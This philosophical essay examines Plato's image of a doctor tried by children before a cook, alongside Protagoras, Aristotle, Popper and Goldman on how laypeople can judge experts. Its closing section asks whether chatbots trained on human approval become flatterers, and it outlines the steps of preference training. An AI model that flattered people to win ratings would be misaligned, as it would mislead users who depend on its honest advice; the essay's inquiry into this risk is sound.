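Irani's most interesting example is the story of the water-carriers (493a–494a). Socrates compares the soul of a man with unlimited desires to a leaky jar that people in the underworld must keep filling, using a sieve. He then describes two men with many jars. One has sound jars, fills them and can rest. The other has rotten jars and must keep filling them day and night or suffer great pain. Socrates asks whether he has persuaded Callicles that the orderly life is happier. Callicles says no, because he thinks the man with full jars no longer feels any pleasure and lives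 like a stone, while living pleasantly means having as much as possible flow in (494a–b).

Irani counts this as teaching because the story gets Callicles to say exactly what he thinks a good life is, which Socrates's questions hadn't done, and Socrates can then examine that view. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, instead thinks Socrates is using the story to instil a true belief by the kind of persuasion he earlier assigned to orators. Renaud sees the myth of judgment after death as another such attempt, made when argument has failed.

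Renaud agrees with Dow that Socrates's own conversations are the true rhetoric, but he thinks they include myths, irony and appeals to shame as well as reasoning. Refutation is a form of discipline for the soul, as bitter medicine is for the body. Socrates differs from the orators he criticises mainly in his purpose, which is to free people from ignorance or at least teach them self-control.

Irani is probably right that the story clarifies Callicles's view, and Renaud is probably right that Socrates hoped for more, since he asks Callicles whether he has changed his mind (493d). By that standard the story failed. Renaud attributes the failure to Callicles, saying that he breaks the rules of discussion and is one of the incurable souls in the final myth. Callicles may be incurable, but if we explain every failure to persuade this way, we never consider whether Socrates used the wrong method.

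Socrates makes all his long speeches in the dialogue to people who can interrupt, object and ask him what he means. The doctor in court can't have that kind of exchange with the children. Irani's view is therefore easier to reconcile with Dow's than it first appears, because Dow allows that Socrates might accept long speeches in other settings, and even teaching a large crowd if there were time.

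If this is right, the doctor should talk to his patients before anyone takes him to court, but this would be very slow. Athens swore in 6,000 jurors a year, so a man who spent one afternoon with each would need more than sixteen years to talk to a single year's jurors. Even an afternoon might not be enough, since Callicles was still unpersuaded after Socrates had talked with him for most of one.

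### The doctor who explains

In later works, Plato asks how a doctor should treat a person who has not yet agreed to anything. In the *Laws*, his last dialogue, an unnamed Athenian describes two kinds of doctor (720a–e). Slave doctors mostly treat slaves, and they neither discuss a patient's complaint with him nor let him talk about it. Such a doctor has what the *Gorgias* calls a knack. He "prescribes what mere experience suggests, as if he had exact knowledge", gives his orders like a tyrant and hurries off to the next patient.

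The free doctor mostly treats free people. He traces the disease back to its beginning, talks with the patient and his friends, learns from the sick man and teaches him as far as he can. He does not prescribe for a patient "until he has won his support first", in the translation printed in Hektoen International's *Plato on free and slave doctors*. The Athenian wants lawgivers to do something similar by putting a persuasive preamble before a law, so that citizens will accept it more willingly (723a).

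This doctor talks partly to find out what is wrong. The slave doctor may miss a symptom that only the patient could report, so his silence can make the treatment worse as well as ruder. Talking beforehand might also have helped the doctor in the *Gorgias*. Plato doesn't say whether the doctor explained anything to the children before he cut them. A child who had been told that the iron would hurt and that his leg would heal afterwards could have judged the treatment by more than the pain. At the trial, the doctor doesn't say that he acted for the children's health until the cook has accused him (522a).

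Explaining takes time, though, and the patient may not want to spend it. Later in the *Laws*, the Athenian imagines an ordinary doctor bursting into laughter at a colleague who discusses the whole nature of the body with his patient (857c–e). The ordinary doctor would call his colleague a fool for educating a man who "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". The Athenian admits that the ordinary doctor might be right.

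The patient's right to refuse can also harm him. If the doctor won't prescribe until he has persuaded the patient, an unpersuaded patient goes untreated, which protects him from an incompetent doctor but can kill him when the doctor is good. The free doctor teaches only as far as he is able, but he still has to win the patient's support. A patient who can't follow the explanation must agree for some other reason, perhaps because he likes the doctor's manner or because someone like Gorgias has talked to him. So the free doctor may still need some of the persuasion that Socrates distrusts, though he starts from a better position than Gorgias because he knows medicine and has listened to the patient.

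### The doctor who doesn't ask

In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea, a Greek city in Italy, takes a much harder line. He says that we call people doctors as long as they have the skill and make our bodies better. It doesn't matter whether we consent to the treatment, whether they cut us, burn us or hurt us in some other way, or whether they follow written rules (293a–c). He uses this to argue that the only correct government is one whose rulers have real knowledge, whether or not their subjects consent.

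The visitor returns to the example at 296b–c, where a doctor fails to persuade a patient, whether a child, a man or a woman, and forces the patient to do something better than the written rules prescribe. He says that the patient can complain of anything except that the doctor made an unskilled and unhealthy mistake. The cook's case against the doctor would fail before this visitor, who judges a doctor by skill and results and would give no weight to the jurors' pain or lack of consent.

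This seems right as a claim about what medicine is, since a surgeon who operates on an unconscious man is still a surgeon. But it doesn't follow that a doctor may do whatever he can do skilfully. A patient who refused an operation and wakes up cured can admit that it succeeded and still think that the surgeon wronged him. When the visitor turns to cities, he rules this complaint out. He defines injustice as a mistake in the craft of ruling, as unhealthy treatment is a mistake in medicine, so people whom a skilled ruler forces into better conduct can't say that he has treated them unjustly (296c–d). Anyone who thinks that consent matters in itself would reject that definition.

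The patient loses his defence against impostors too. The visitor's rule protects only a doctor who really has the skill, but a quack would also claim to have it. The visitor sees this problem, at least for cities. He says people don't believe anyone could be fit to hold such power and use it justly, and they expect anyone who held it to harm and kill whomever he likes (301c–d). Without a ruler fit for that power, cities have to make do with written laws (301d–e).

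The visitor still gives orators the role of persuading a crowd by telling stories instead of by teaching, but the statesman decides when to use persuasion and when to use force (304c–d). Dow compares this with Gorgias's visits to the sick, where the doctor likewise decides what the orator should persuade people to do. Under this arrangement the patient may be spared force, but he agrees because of a story, without learning why he needs the treatment. If the story doesn't work, the statesman can still choose force.

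## Are citizens like children?

The jurors at the doctor's trial are children, but the men who tried Socrates were all at least thirty. Plato's comparison fits them only if there is a science of what is good for citizens, as there is a science of health, and ordinary citizens lack it. They must also judge their advisers by immediate pleasure, as the children do when they side with the cook. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, many adults know no medicine but still take a bitter drug because they want to get well.

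Real children also have parents, who choose their doctor. The parents usually know no medicine, but they can see how the child is getting on and can send the doctor away. A city has no one in that role. If the citizens aren't fit to judge the doctor, either he judges himself or some smaller group judges him, and its members would have to show that they aren't like children too.

### Is there a medicine for cities?

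People believe in medicine largely because doctors cure some of their patients. Politics has no such record, by Socrates's own account. He says he knows of nobody who has shown himself a good statesman in Athens (517a), and he claims only to attempt the craft himself (521d). This doesn't prove the craft is impossible, since there must have been a first good doctor too. But it seems unfair to call jurors childish for failing to recognise a skill that nobody had yet shown them.

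In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras promises to make his pupils good citizens (319a), and Socrates doubts that anyone can teach such a craft. He points out that the Athenians, whom he calls wise, listen to anyone on policy but not on shipbuilding, and he infers that they think nobody can teach policy (319b–d). He adds that even the best citizens cannot pass on their excellence, and that Pericles did not train his sons in his own (319e–320a). In the *Gorgias*, by contrast, Socrates treats the care of souls as a craft like medicine, and a craft that can explain its procedures ought to be teachable.

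A city also differs from a patient because its citizens' interests can conflict. A doctor never has to make one patient ill to cure another, but the Assembly voted on wars and finance, which could enrich one citizen and ruin his neighbour, so there might be no single good for an expert to know. Socrates can answer that the good he has in mind is an orderly and just soul (504d–e), which one man can have without taking it from anybody else. But then his expert could give little advice on much of the Assembly's business. Someone who knew all about souls might see that greed was driving a vote to send out a fleet, but wouldn't know whether the fleet would win.

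### Protagoras on what every citizen knows

Protagoras answers Socrates with a story. Epimetheus hands out fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so Prometheus steals fire and the crafts for them. Humans can now house and feed themselves, but they live scattered, and wild beasts kill them. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again (320d–322c). Zeus therefore sends Hermes to bring them respect and right. Hermes asks whether to distribute these like the crafts, with one doctor serving many people. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because cities could not exist if only a few people had them (322c–d).

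Protagoras denies that justice is like medicine in the way the doctor's trial requires, as a skill that only a few people have. He concludes that the Athenians are right to listen to only a few people on shipbuilding but to anyone on policy (322d–323a). His story does not make justice quite universal, since Zeus orders cities to put to death anyone who cannot share in it (322d).

Protagoras's myth proves nothing, but he also gives arguments. If a man falsely claims to play the flute, people laugh at him or get annoyed. But if an unjust man admits in public that he is unjust, they think he is mad, because they believe everyone should at least claim to be just (323a–c). This shows only that people expect one another to claim to be just, and they could expect that even if they were all unjust.

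Protagoras's account of education is better. People pity a man for being ugly or puny, but they get angry with an unjust man and punish him, which would make little sense if nobody could learn justice (323d–324c). Nurses, parents, schoolmasters, poets and finally the laws all teach it, starting in early childhood (325c–326d). Because everyone teaches virtue, nobody stands out as its teacher, just as nobody stands out as the Athenians' teacher of Greek (327e–328a).

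The comparison with Greek is the strongest part of the speech. Ordinary speakers can tell at once that a sentence is wrong, but they usually can't state the rule, so by the standards of the *Gorgias* they have only a knack. Yet they judge Greek very reliably. If judging what is just is similar, jurors could lack knowledge in Socrates's strict sense and still be nothing like children.

A whole people can be wrong about justice in a way it can hardly be wrong about its own language, where common usage settles what is correct. Most Athenian citizens took slavery for granted, and they learnt to do so from one another. Protagoras also sets a low standard for success. He says that the most unjust man who grew up among laws is a craftsman of justice compared with savages who have no laws (327c–d). Meeting that standard may be enough for people to live together, but it doesn't show that they can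 judge a treaty or notice when everyone's standards are slipping.

Protagoras does allow for experts, and charges fees as one. But he says we should be thankful for anyone who is even a little better than us at showing the way to virtue (328a–b). He is describing a gap between adults, which is much smaller than the gap between a doctor and a child.

### Aristotle on the guest and the cook

In the *Politics*, Aristotle gives a different argument for letting ordinary people judge. He says that many people together may be better than the few best, as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one man pays for. Each person has some share of virtue and good sense, and in music and poetry different people understand different parts, so together they understand the whole (1281a–b).

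Even the children might benefit from pooling what they know. One may remember that his leg healed after the doctor cut it, and another that he was sick after the cook's best dinner. Neither fact proves much alone, but a jury that heard both would have some reason to doubt the cook. The cook reminds the children of the doctor's painful treatments and the treats he gave them himself, but says nothing about how they felt afterwards.

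Landemore's *Democratic Reason* describes a modern revival of the idea that many heads are better than one, helped by a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that each of 501 jurors has a 55% chance of voting for the right side, and that the jurors err independently. The majority will then be right about 99% of the time. If each juror has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 1% of the time. Adding jurors makes the majority more reliable if each is better than a coin toss, and less reliable if each is worse.

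It also matters whether jurors make their mistakes independently. If one clever speech fools nearly all of them on three days out of ten, the court will go wrong on at least those days, however many jurors it has. This fits Plato's case, because all the jurors have eaten the same cook's dinners.

Aristotle says his argument can't hold for every crowd, or it would hold for brutes, and some people are hardly different from brutes (1281b). Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, thinks Aristotle means a particular kind of multitude, the citizen-soldiers who rule in a moderate constitution. On this reading, they understand politics less well than the best few among them, but together they have more experience and so make better decisions about particular policies. Hatzistavrou also points out that Aristotle soon compares ordinary citizens to impure food, which is wholesome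 when mixed with pure food. This suggests that ordinary citizens judge well only alongside better ones, which doesn't fit the claim that they surpass the better ones.

Aristotle then raises an objection that would fit in the *Gorgias*, that only a doctor can judge whether a doctor has healed a patient, so doctors should answer to doctors and other people to their peers. He replies that there are three kinds of physician: the ordinary practitioner, the master, and the intelligent person who has studied the art. People trust the third kind to judge as much as they trust the professionals (1281b–1282a). Ober's *Democracy's Wisdom* (2013) draws on Aristotle for a less demanding view, in which minimally competent voters can choose well by weighing the reputations and arguments of experts in several fields.

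Aristotle's last point is that people who use what experts make can judge it better than the experts. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and "the guest will judge better of a feast than the cook" (1282a).

Plato treats the people who eat the food as the worst judges of the cook in the *Gorgias*, while Aristotle treats them as the best in the *Politics*. Both can be right, because they are asking different questions. People hold feasts to enjoy them, so a guest who enjoyed one knows most of what there is to know about whether it was good. The boys at 464d had to say which man understood healthy food, and they could learn almost nothing about that from enjoying what they ate.

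Medicine falls somewhere in between. A patient knows better than any doctor whether his leg still hurts and whether he can walk to the market, but he is a worse judge of whether the treatment helped, since he might have recovered anyway. And while a householder whose roof leaks in the first winter can call the builder back, a patient whose medicine is slowly poisoning him may feel well until nobody can save him. Even the pilot may not learn that his rudder is weak until he is in a storm.

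### The fattened city

A defender of the citizens could point to how well Athens did as evidence that they were not like children. Ober argues in *Political Dissent in Democratic Athens* that this success was a problem for the city's elite critics, who assumed that ordinary men couldn't rule themselves and so had to explain why popular rule lasted and seemed to work. In later work that Landemore cites, he claims that the Athenians gathered and used information more efficiently than their rivals.

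Socrates answers that people mistake a swelling for greatness (518e). He compares them to the customers of cooks like Mithaikos. The customers fall ill long after the dinners that fattened them, blame whoever is advising them by then, and keep praising the cooks (518b–e).

Socrates says that Themistocles, Cimon and Pericles fed Athens in the same way, stuffing it with "harbors and arsenals and walls and tribute and suchlike trash" without regard for temperance and justice (519a). When the illness comes, the citizens will blame the advisers they have then, perhaps Callicles or Alcibiades, who are at most partly responsible (519a–b).

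Plato's first readers knew that in 404 BC the Spartans had defeated Athens, ended its empire and made the Athenians pull down the harbour walls that Themistocles had begun to build nearly ninety years earlier. No juror in 404 was old enough to have learnt from his own experience where that policy led.

The delay between pleasure and harm gives Plato his best reply to Protagoras and Aristotle, because the reply doesn't require the citizens to be stupid. An excellent judge of dinners can still praise the cook who is making him ill, since he tastes the food tonight and falls ill years later. If citizens learn about justice from one another, as Protagoras says, they will also pass on this mistake. Socrates can also say that they behave like children because their leaders have always fed them. He has heard that Pericles made the Athenians idle, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing public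 fees (515e), which included jurors' pay.

Socrates doesn't apply the reply consistently, though. Shortly before it, he argues that Pericles was a bad statesman because the Athenians convicted him of embezzlement at the end of his life. A herdsman who takes over gentle animals and leaves them kicking and biting is a bad herdsman, and the people in Pericles's care ended up attacking him (515e–516d). But if sick people blame whoever is nearby, the conviction is no evidence that Pericles harmed them. Socrates can't treat a hostile verdict as proof against Pericles but as a patient's mistake in his own case, unless he has some other way to tell who caused the harm.

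Bad advisers can use the same excuse, since anyone whose advice has just failed can blame the damage on his predecessors, and sometimes he will be right. If success counts as swelling and defeat as the illness, nothing that happened to Athens could count in the citizens' favour.

### The power to dismiss the doctor

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argues in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato started from the wrong question, who should rule, and so never asked how anyone could control the rulers. Popper calls a government democratic if the people can get rid of it without a revolution. He thinks it is better to accept a bad policy that people can work peacefully to change than to submit to a tyrant, however wise. He doesn't claim that majorities are right, or that democracies choose better policies than a benevolent tyrant would.

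Popper could therefore concede that citizens are as bad at politics as the children are at medicine. Citizens would still need the power to dismiss their rulers, because of what rulers might do if nobody could dismiss them. *The Power of the Multitude* argues similarly that Plato's followers and their opponents, by debating who is wise enough to govern, have both neglected the best reason for democracy, which is that it helps to stop anyone from consolidating and abusing power. Aristotle also had a practical reason to share power. He thought a state that shuts many poor men out of office would be full of enemies, so he approved of letting them elect officials and call them to account, as the lawgiver Solon did, but not hold office individually (1281b).

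Popper's argument supports giving people a power whose misuse they can correct. The children's power is different, because an executed doctor cannot be called back as a dismissed one can. The Athenians also had a milder procedure, ostracism, which sent a man away for ten years but let him keep his property. They recalled Aristides the Just early when the Persians invaded. Socrates counts the ostracism of Cimon as a sign of how badly Cimon had looked after the citizens (516d). On Popper's view, it looks more like a tolerable way for citizens to be wrong, unlike their verdict on Socrates, which nobody could reverse.

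### Do the children grow up?

Popper also denies that the real Socrates thought citizens incapable of learning. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an uneducated slave through some geometry, which Popper takes as an attempt to prove that anyone can grasp abstract ideas. On this reading, when Socrates called himself the only politician of his day, he meant that he taught citizens to criticise themselves while others flattered them. Popper sees that someone could use this to argue against all democratic control, by asking how uneducated people could judge the person whose task is to educate them. He calls that argument un-Socratic, because Socrates claimed no authority except that he knew how little he knew.

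Ricciardone (2014), in *We are the Disease*, reads the same boast as a bid for power, in which a single wise man leads and improves "an ignorant, infantile mass". The text is a problem for both readings. Socrates makes the boast and compares himself to the doctor in the same speech (521d–e), so Popper can't easily attribute the boast to the real Socrates and the jury of children to Plato. And if Plato meant that the citizens would always need a master, children were an odd choice, because children grow up. The livestock in the argument about Pericles would have suited that point better, since livestock always need a herdsman.

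Most children don't grow up to be doctors, but they do learn what doctors are for and why a well-meaning doctor may have to hurt them. An adult jury with that understanding would at least have considered the doctor's defence that he did it all for their health (522a).

Several of Socrates's remarks suggest that the citizens' ignorance is of this curable kind. He says the orator fails to teach a court because time is short (455a), and he thinks that repeated and better discussion would persuade Callicles (513c–d). In Lamb's translation, the sick diners are "too ignorant" to blame the right people, but the Greek phrase, which Ricciardone prints, is *di' apeirian*, "through inexperience" (518c–d).

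People don't always learn from experience, however. A child who touches a hot pan learns from it because the pain comes at once. The diners have often been ill, but they learn the wrong lesson every time. Popper describes a related problem, which he thinks puzzled Socrates a great deal. The people who most need teaching don't know enough to see that they need it. If they choose their own advisers, they may well choose ones who will leave them as they are.

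People could stay ignorant for generations even though somebody could teach them. Whether they are able to learn still matters, because it affects how much power an expert could claim over them. If citizens could never learn, there would be a case for putting them permanently in the care of someone who knew better. If they can learn, their guardian should be working to make himself unnecessary, as a parent does. But he would be a poor judge of when he had succeeded, since he would lose his position by admitting it. An Athenian boy came of age at eighteen, whether or not his father thought him ready, but there is no agreed age at which a whole people has learnt enough.

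## How can people without medical knowledge tell a doctor from a cook?

Unlike Plato's readers, the children on the jury don't know that the man on trial is a doctor (521e). They see two adults who disagree about food and drugs, and they have to work out for themselves which one to believe.

A quack could use the doctor's whole defence (522a). A man who knows no medicine could burn and starve his patients, do them nothing but harm, and still tell the court that he did it all for their health and that the jurors are shouting because they are childish. A conviction is therefore no evidence that the convicted man is a doctor, since a childish jury would convict a good doctor and a sensible jury would convict a quack. Popularity is no better as evidence, because the children love the cook.

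Unpopularity is at most weak evidence that a man is a doctor. A hated man probably isn't a successful flatterer, because flatterers usually have plenty of friends, but he could still be an incompetent, a crank or a bully who can't cure anybody.

### Only a doctor can examine a doctor

The strictest version of this difficulty is in Plato's *Charmides*, which Lamb translated in 1927. Socrates is discussing temperance, or self-control and good sense, with Critias, an Athenian aristocrat. Critias defines it as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself, and thinks that whoever had it could tell what he and other people know and don't know. Socrates argues that such a person still couldn't tell a real doctor from a pretender (170d–e). His argument goes like this:

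- Medicine is a science of health and disease, and this subject is what distinguishes it from other sciences (171a–b).
- So anyone examining a doctor has to look at how he handles health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right (171b).
- Nobody can answer those questions without knowing medicine (171b–c).
- So only a doctor can tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or who sincerely thinks he is (171c).

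Socrates sees how much people lose if this is right. If they could recognise knowledge they didn't share, they would give every task to someone who knew how to do it, and households and cities run this way would make no mistakes (171d–172a). But he says that no such science can be found anywhere (172a). Early in the dialogue, Critias gets the young Charmides to come over by pretending that Socrates is a doctor with a cure for his headaches (155b).

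On this argument, adults who know no medicine are in the same position as the children. A sick man could recognise a doctor only if he already knew enough to treat himself. The argument is also a problem for Socrates, who questions generals, poets and teachers of rhetoric without claiming to know their subjects. He could reply that he tests whether people contradict themselves, and that someone with no medical knowledge can notice when a doctor says two incompatible things about a fever. But a consistent quack would pass this test, and a good doctor who was bad at answering questions might fail it.

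The weakest step in Socrates' argument is the claim that only a doctor can find out whether a doctor acted rightly. He argues as though the examiner had to check the doctor's reasoning, but a layman who can't tell whether the hot iron was a good idea can often see a month later whether the leg has healed.

### Who taught you, and whom have you cured?

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates does propose looking at results. He asks Callicles to imagine that the two of them want to build walls, arsenals or temples for the city. They should ask themselves whether they understand building and who taught them (514a–b), and whether they have ever put up a building privately, for themselves or a friend, and if so whether it was handsome or ugly (514b). Taking on public work would be sensible if they had studied under reputable masters and put up many fine buildings, first with their masters and then alone, but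 senseless if they had no teacher and had put up no buildings or only worthless ones (514c).

Next he imagines that they want to be public physicians. The questions are now whether Socrates is in good health himself and whether anyone, slave or free, has ever got rid of a disease thanks to him (514d), with no mention of teachers. The candidates should first have had plenty of private practice, "sometimes with indifferent results, sometimes with success". Starting in public practice would be like learning pottery on a wine-jar (514e), one of the largest pots a potter makes. So Socrates doesn't expect a perfect record, but he wants beginners to make their mistakes on a small scale, before a whole city depends on them.

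These tests avoid much of the difficulty in the *Charmides*, because someone who isn't a builder can see that a temple has fallen down. But they become harder to apply as Socrates moves from buildings to bodies and then to souls. A patient usually knows whether his fever has gone, though not what cured it. Socrates then asks Callicles, who is just starting a public career, to name one person who used to be wicked, unjust, licentious and foolish and whom he has made honourable (515a). Callicles only accuses Socrates of being contentious (515b). If he had named somebody, Socrates would have had to decide whether that person had really improved, since a flatterer's friends would also say that he had made them better.

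Socrates would do badly on the question about teachers, since in Plato's *Laches* he says he never had a teacher in the care of the soul (186c). He does better on results. In the *Apology*, he points to the fathers and brothers of young men who have spent time with him, names several of them, including Plato's brother Adeimantus, and asks why none has come forward to accuse him (33d–34a). He says the young men might defend him because he has corrupted them, but their older relatives have no such reason (34b).

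Socrates's appeal to the young men's relatives is much better evidence than the doctor's assurance that he meant well, because the jurors could see the relatives sitting in court. The doctor in the *Gorgias* could have done something similar by calling the mother of a child who had recovered. But if the relatives have no complaint, that suggests only that Socrates did the young men no harm, not that he made them better.

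### Pericles and the kicking horses

Socrates tests whether Pericles, one of the four statesmen Callicles admires, improved the Athenians. If Pericles was a good statesman, they must have been worse when he made his first speeches than when he made his last (515d). Socrates judges the change by how they treated him. Since they convicted him at the end of his life, Socrates likens him to a herdsman whose animals learn to kick and bite (515e–516b).

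Socrates adds that just people are gentle, citing a saying of Homer's that isn't in our texts, so the Athenians must have become more unjust as they became wilder (516c). The other three statesmen do no better, since the Athenians ostracised Cimon and Themistocles and sentenced Miltiades, the victor of Marathon, to be thrown into the *barathron*, a pit for condemned criminals (516d–e). Socrates argues that good charioteers don't stay in the chariot in their first race and then fall out later, when they have trained their horses and become better drivers (516e).

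This test compares the Athenians before and after Pericles, but it can't show what they would have been like without him. They convicted him in 430 BC, during a war with Sparta and a deadly plague. Sick people living in crowded conditions might turn on any leader, although Pericles had himself advised the Athenians to crowd inside the walls. The historian Thucydides says that they fined him and soon elected him general again (2.65). By Socrates's measure they went wild and then quickly became tame again, which suggests that Socrates was measuring their mood rather than their character.

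### Can a city unjustly condemn a good leader?

Socrates generalizes his verdict on Pericles, claiming that no city has ever unjustly ruined its own ruler. When a city prosecutes a statesman, people protest that it is unjustly ruining a man who has served it well for years, and Socrates calls this a lie (519b–c). He compares such statesmen to sophists who claim to teach virtue and then accuse their pupils of cheating them of their fees (519c). If the pupils had learnt justice they wouldn't cheat, so a sophist who complains about them is admitting that his lessons failed (519d, 520b). A running coach can complain of being cheated, because he only makes people faster, and slowness isn't what makes people cheat. But someone who removes injustice "need never have a fear of being unjustly treated" (520c–d).

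Soon afterwards, though, Socrates claims to attempt true statesmanship himself and predicts his own unjust conviction (521c–522c). He can't hold all of the following:

1. A true statesman makes the citizens just.
2. Just citizens don't treat their benefactor unjustly.
3. Socrates is a true statesman.
4. The citizens will unjustly condemn Socrates.

A prosecutor who had overheard the conversation could use it against Socrates. If the Athenians convict him, then by his own rule either he deserves it or he has failed to make them just, and he is no better a keeper than Pericles.

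Schofield (2023) notes in *Callicles' Return* that scholars have written much less about this last part of the argument with Callicles, from 509 to 522, than about the earlier parts. The easiest defense of Socrates is that he claims only to *attempt* the craft, so he needn't yet have made anyone just. But he also calls himself the only man of his time who "manages affairs of state" (521d), which sounds like more than an attempt. And if trying is enough to excuse Socrates, Pericles's friends can say that Pericles tried too.

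*Socrates the Politician*, an article on 521d, defends the bolder view that Socrates claims genuine political knowledge there. This view has to explain why he says elsewhere that he doesn't know what is just, and why his activity doesn't seem to meet his own criteria for politics. The article's explanation rests on the kind of knowledge he claims and on the effect his questions have on Callicles. But Callicles is weak evidence of Socrates's success, because he concedes a great deal without showing any sign of living differently. Socrates therefore couldn't name him in answer to the question at 515a.

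Dow's reading of true politics as Socrates's own private conversation suggests a better defence. If Socrates never led the city, the rule about rulers doesn't apply to him, and most of the jurors who condemn him are people he never treated. Pericles can't use this defence, because he had the whole city in his charge for decades. But the defence fits badly with the image of the trial, in which the cook tells the jurors that the doctor has hurt "you all" (521e). That accusation would have no basis if the jurors stood for people Socrates never treated.

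Socrates might also say that nobody can ruin a good man, since he tells Callicles that a really good man will come to no harm (527d). This would deal with the word "ruined" at 519c, but not with the claim that whoever removes injustice needn't fear unjust *treatment* (520d). Socrates plainly expects such treatment, because he describes his possible execution as "a villain killing a good man" (521b).

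It seems better to give up the rule, which counts even against people Socrates approves of. Renaud quotes a suggestion by Laurent Pernot, a historian of rhetoric, that if the dialogue contains any example of a true orator, it must be Aristides the Just or Socrates. Athens ostracised Aristides and executed Socrates. The rule also treats a city as a single pupil who either has learnt justice or hasn't. A jury decides by majority, so Socrates could have made 220 of his 500 jurors perfectly just and still have died. Without the rule, though, Socrates can no longer use the verdict against Pericles as evidence that Pericles was a bad statesman.

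### Evidence that a layman can use

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, credits the *Charmides* with stating the problem directly. He asks how a novice can reasonably trust one supposed expert more than another without becoming an expert himself. He defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. A reputation for expertise isn't enough, so the cook could be thought an expert on health without being one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

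**Arguments.** The children can't check most of what a doctor says about disease. Goldman thinks they might still learn something from how a debate goes. If the doctor could answer everything the cook said, and the cook could never answer the doctor, that would be some sign that the doctor knew more. But Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. In a note drawing on the legal scholar Scott Brewer, he adds that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay for it, as they did in the days of the sophists. The cook could fake this evidence by taking lessons from Gorgias. At the trial he wouldn't need them, because the children shout down the doctor after one sentence.

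**Agreement.** The cook could bring fifty other cooks to say that he was right about food. Goldman argues that their number matters only if each of them is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a master cook calls a dish healthy 80% of the time when it is and 40% of the time when it isn't. A child who was 50% sure the dish was healthy should be 67% sure after hearing him call it healthy. If a second, equally reliable cook judged for himself and agreed, the child should be 80% sure. But if the others were fifty pupils who each repeat the master's opinion nine times out of ten, whether or not it is true, their agreement would leave the child at 67%.

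In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument against doing so holds in general, and says that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A large following can be evidence about a leader if his followers had good reasons for choosing him. But the cook's followers chose him for his dinners, so they are evidence only that his food tastes good.

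One way is to check credentials by asking who taught each man, as Socrates suggests (514b). But Athens didn't license doctors, and the Assembly, which Gorgias said would prefer an orator to a doctor (456b–c), chose the public physicians. The cook might also have had a famous teacher, such as Mithaikos, who wrote a well-known book on cookery (518b). To check either man's credentials, a child would have to know whether the people who gave them were experts on health, which is the same problem as telling a doctor from a cook.

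**Bias.** Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A child could ask what the cook and the doctor each stand to gain. The cook wants customers, but doctors also charge fees, and the doctor, as the defendant, has good reason to say that he meant well.

Socrates suggests a cleverer way to use money as evidence. Someone who really makes people just can afford to work without a fee, because his pupils will want to repay him (520c–e). A teacher of virtue who insists on cash in advance therefore seems to have little faith in his lessons. In the *Apology*, Socrates cites his poverty as evidence that he never took payment (31c). Teaching for free is harder to fake than a smooth speech because the teacher gives up income, but a man who wants power more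 than money might gladly teach for nothing. This evidence also doesn't help against an honest cook, who believes that his dishes are healthy and has no hidden motive for the children to discover.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may be able to check later what only an expert can judge today. Ordinary people can't now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, a layman can see whether a patient recovers after treatment, and a healer who keeps choosing the right drug out of thousands is unlikely to be guessing. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others, so a credential may be some evidence of expertise if it traces back to people with good records.

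This answers the *Charmides*, and it is why a recovery changed the child's mind in the invented example about friends, enemies and doctors. The cook can't easily fake a cure, but he can take credit for one, since many illnesses go away without treatment and a child who got better while eating the cook's dinners might well thank him. Goldman requires that patients recover faster than untreated people, which one child can't learn from his own case. The cook also benefits from the delay before his dinners make anyone ill (518c–d).

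The children would judge better if someone had written down who was ill, who treated them and what happened next. Greek doctors kept notes of this kind. The *Epidemics*, a set of medical books traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, follows individual patients day by day, and many of them die. But the children would need such notes before the trial because, as Goldman says, a juror cannot leave to look up the records of the experts in front of him.

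Statesmen are even harder to judge by their records than doctors are. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* reports the philosopher Renford Bambrough's objection that Plato's comparisons with medicine and navigation assume that experts can settle political questions as they settle questions in those crafts. Doctors and patients agree that the patient should get well. The Athenians thought that harbours and tribute had made their city great, while Socrates thought they had made it sick (518e–519a), so they would judge the same record in opposite ways. In Socrates's myth, the judges of the dead can see the scars that perjury and injustice leave on a naked soul (524d–525a), but living jurors cannot.

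## Do AI systems trained on human approval become flatterers?

The children on the doctor's jury vote once, and their vote doesn't change how he practises medicine. Companies that make AI chatbots collect thousands of human judgments and use them to change how the chatbots respond. If the people judging prefer what pleases them, as the children do, this training could turn a chatbot that gives good advice into one that flatters, like Plato's cook.

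A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learnt from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. With only this training, a model continues whatever text it receives, which is different from answering a question well. Companies therefore add preference training, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its classic form it goes like this:

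1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A person, called a rater, chooses the best one.
3. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict a large number of these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the more often raters would choose one answer over another, the bigger the gap between the two scores.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

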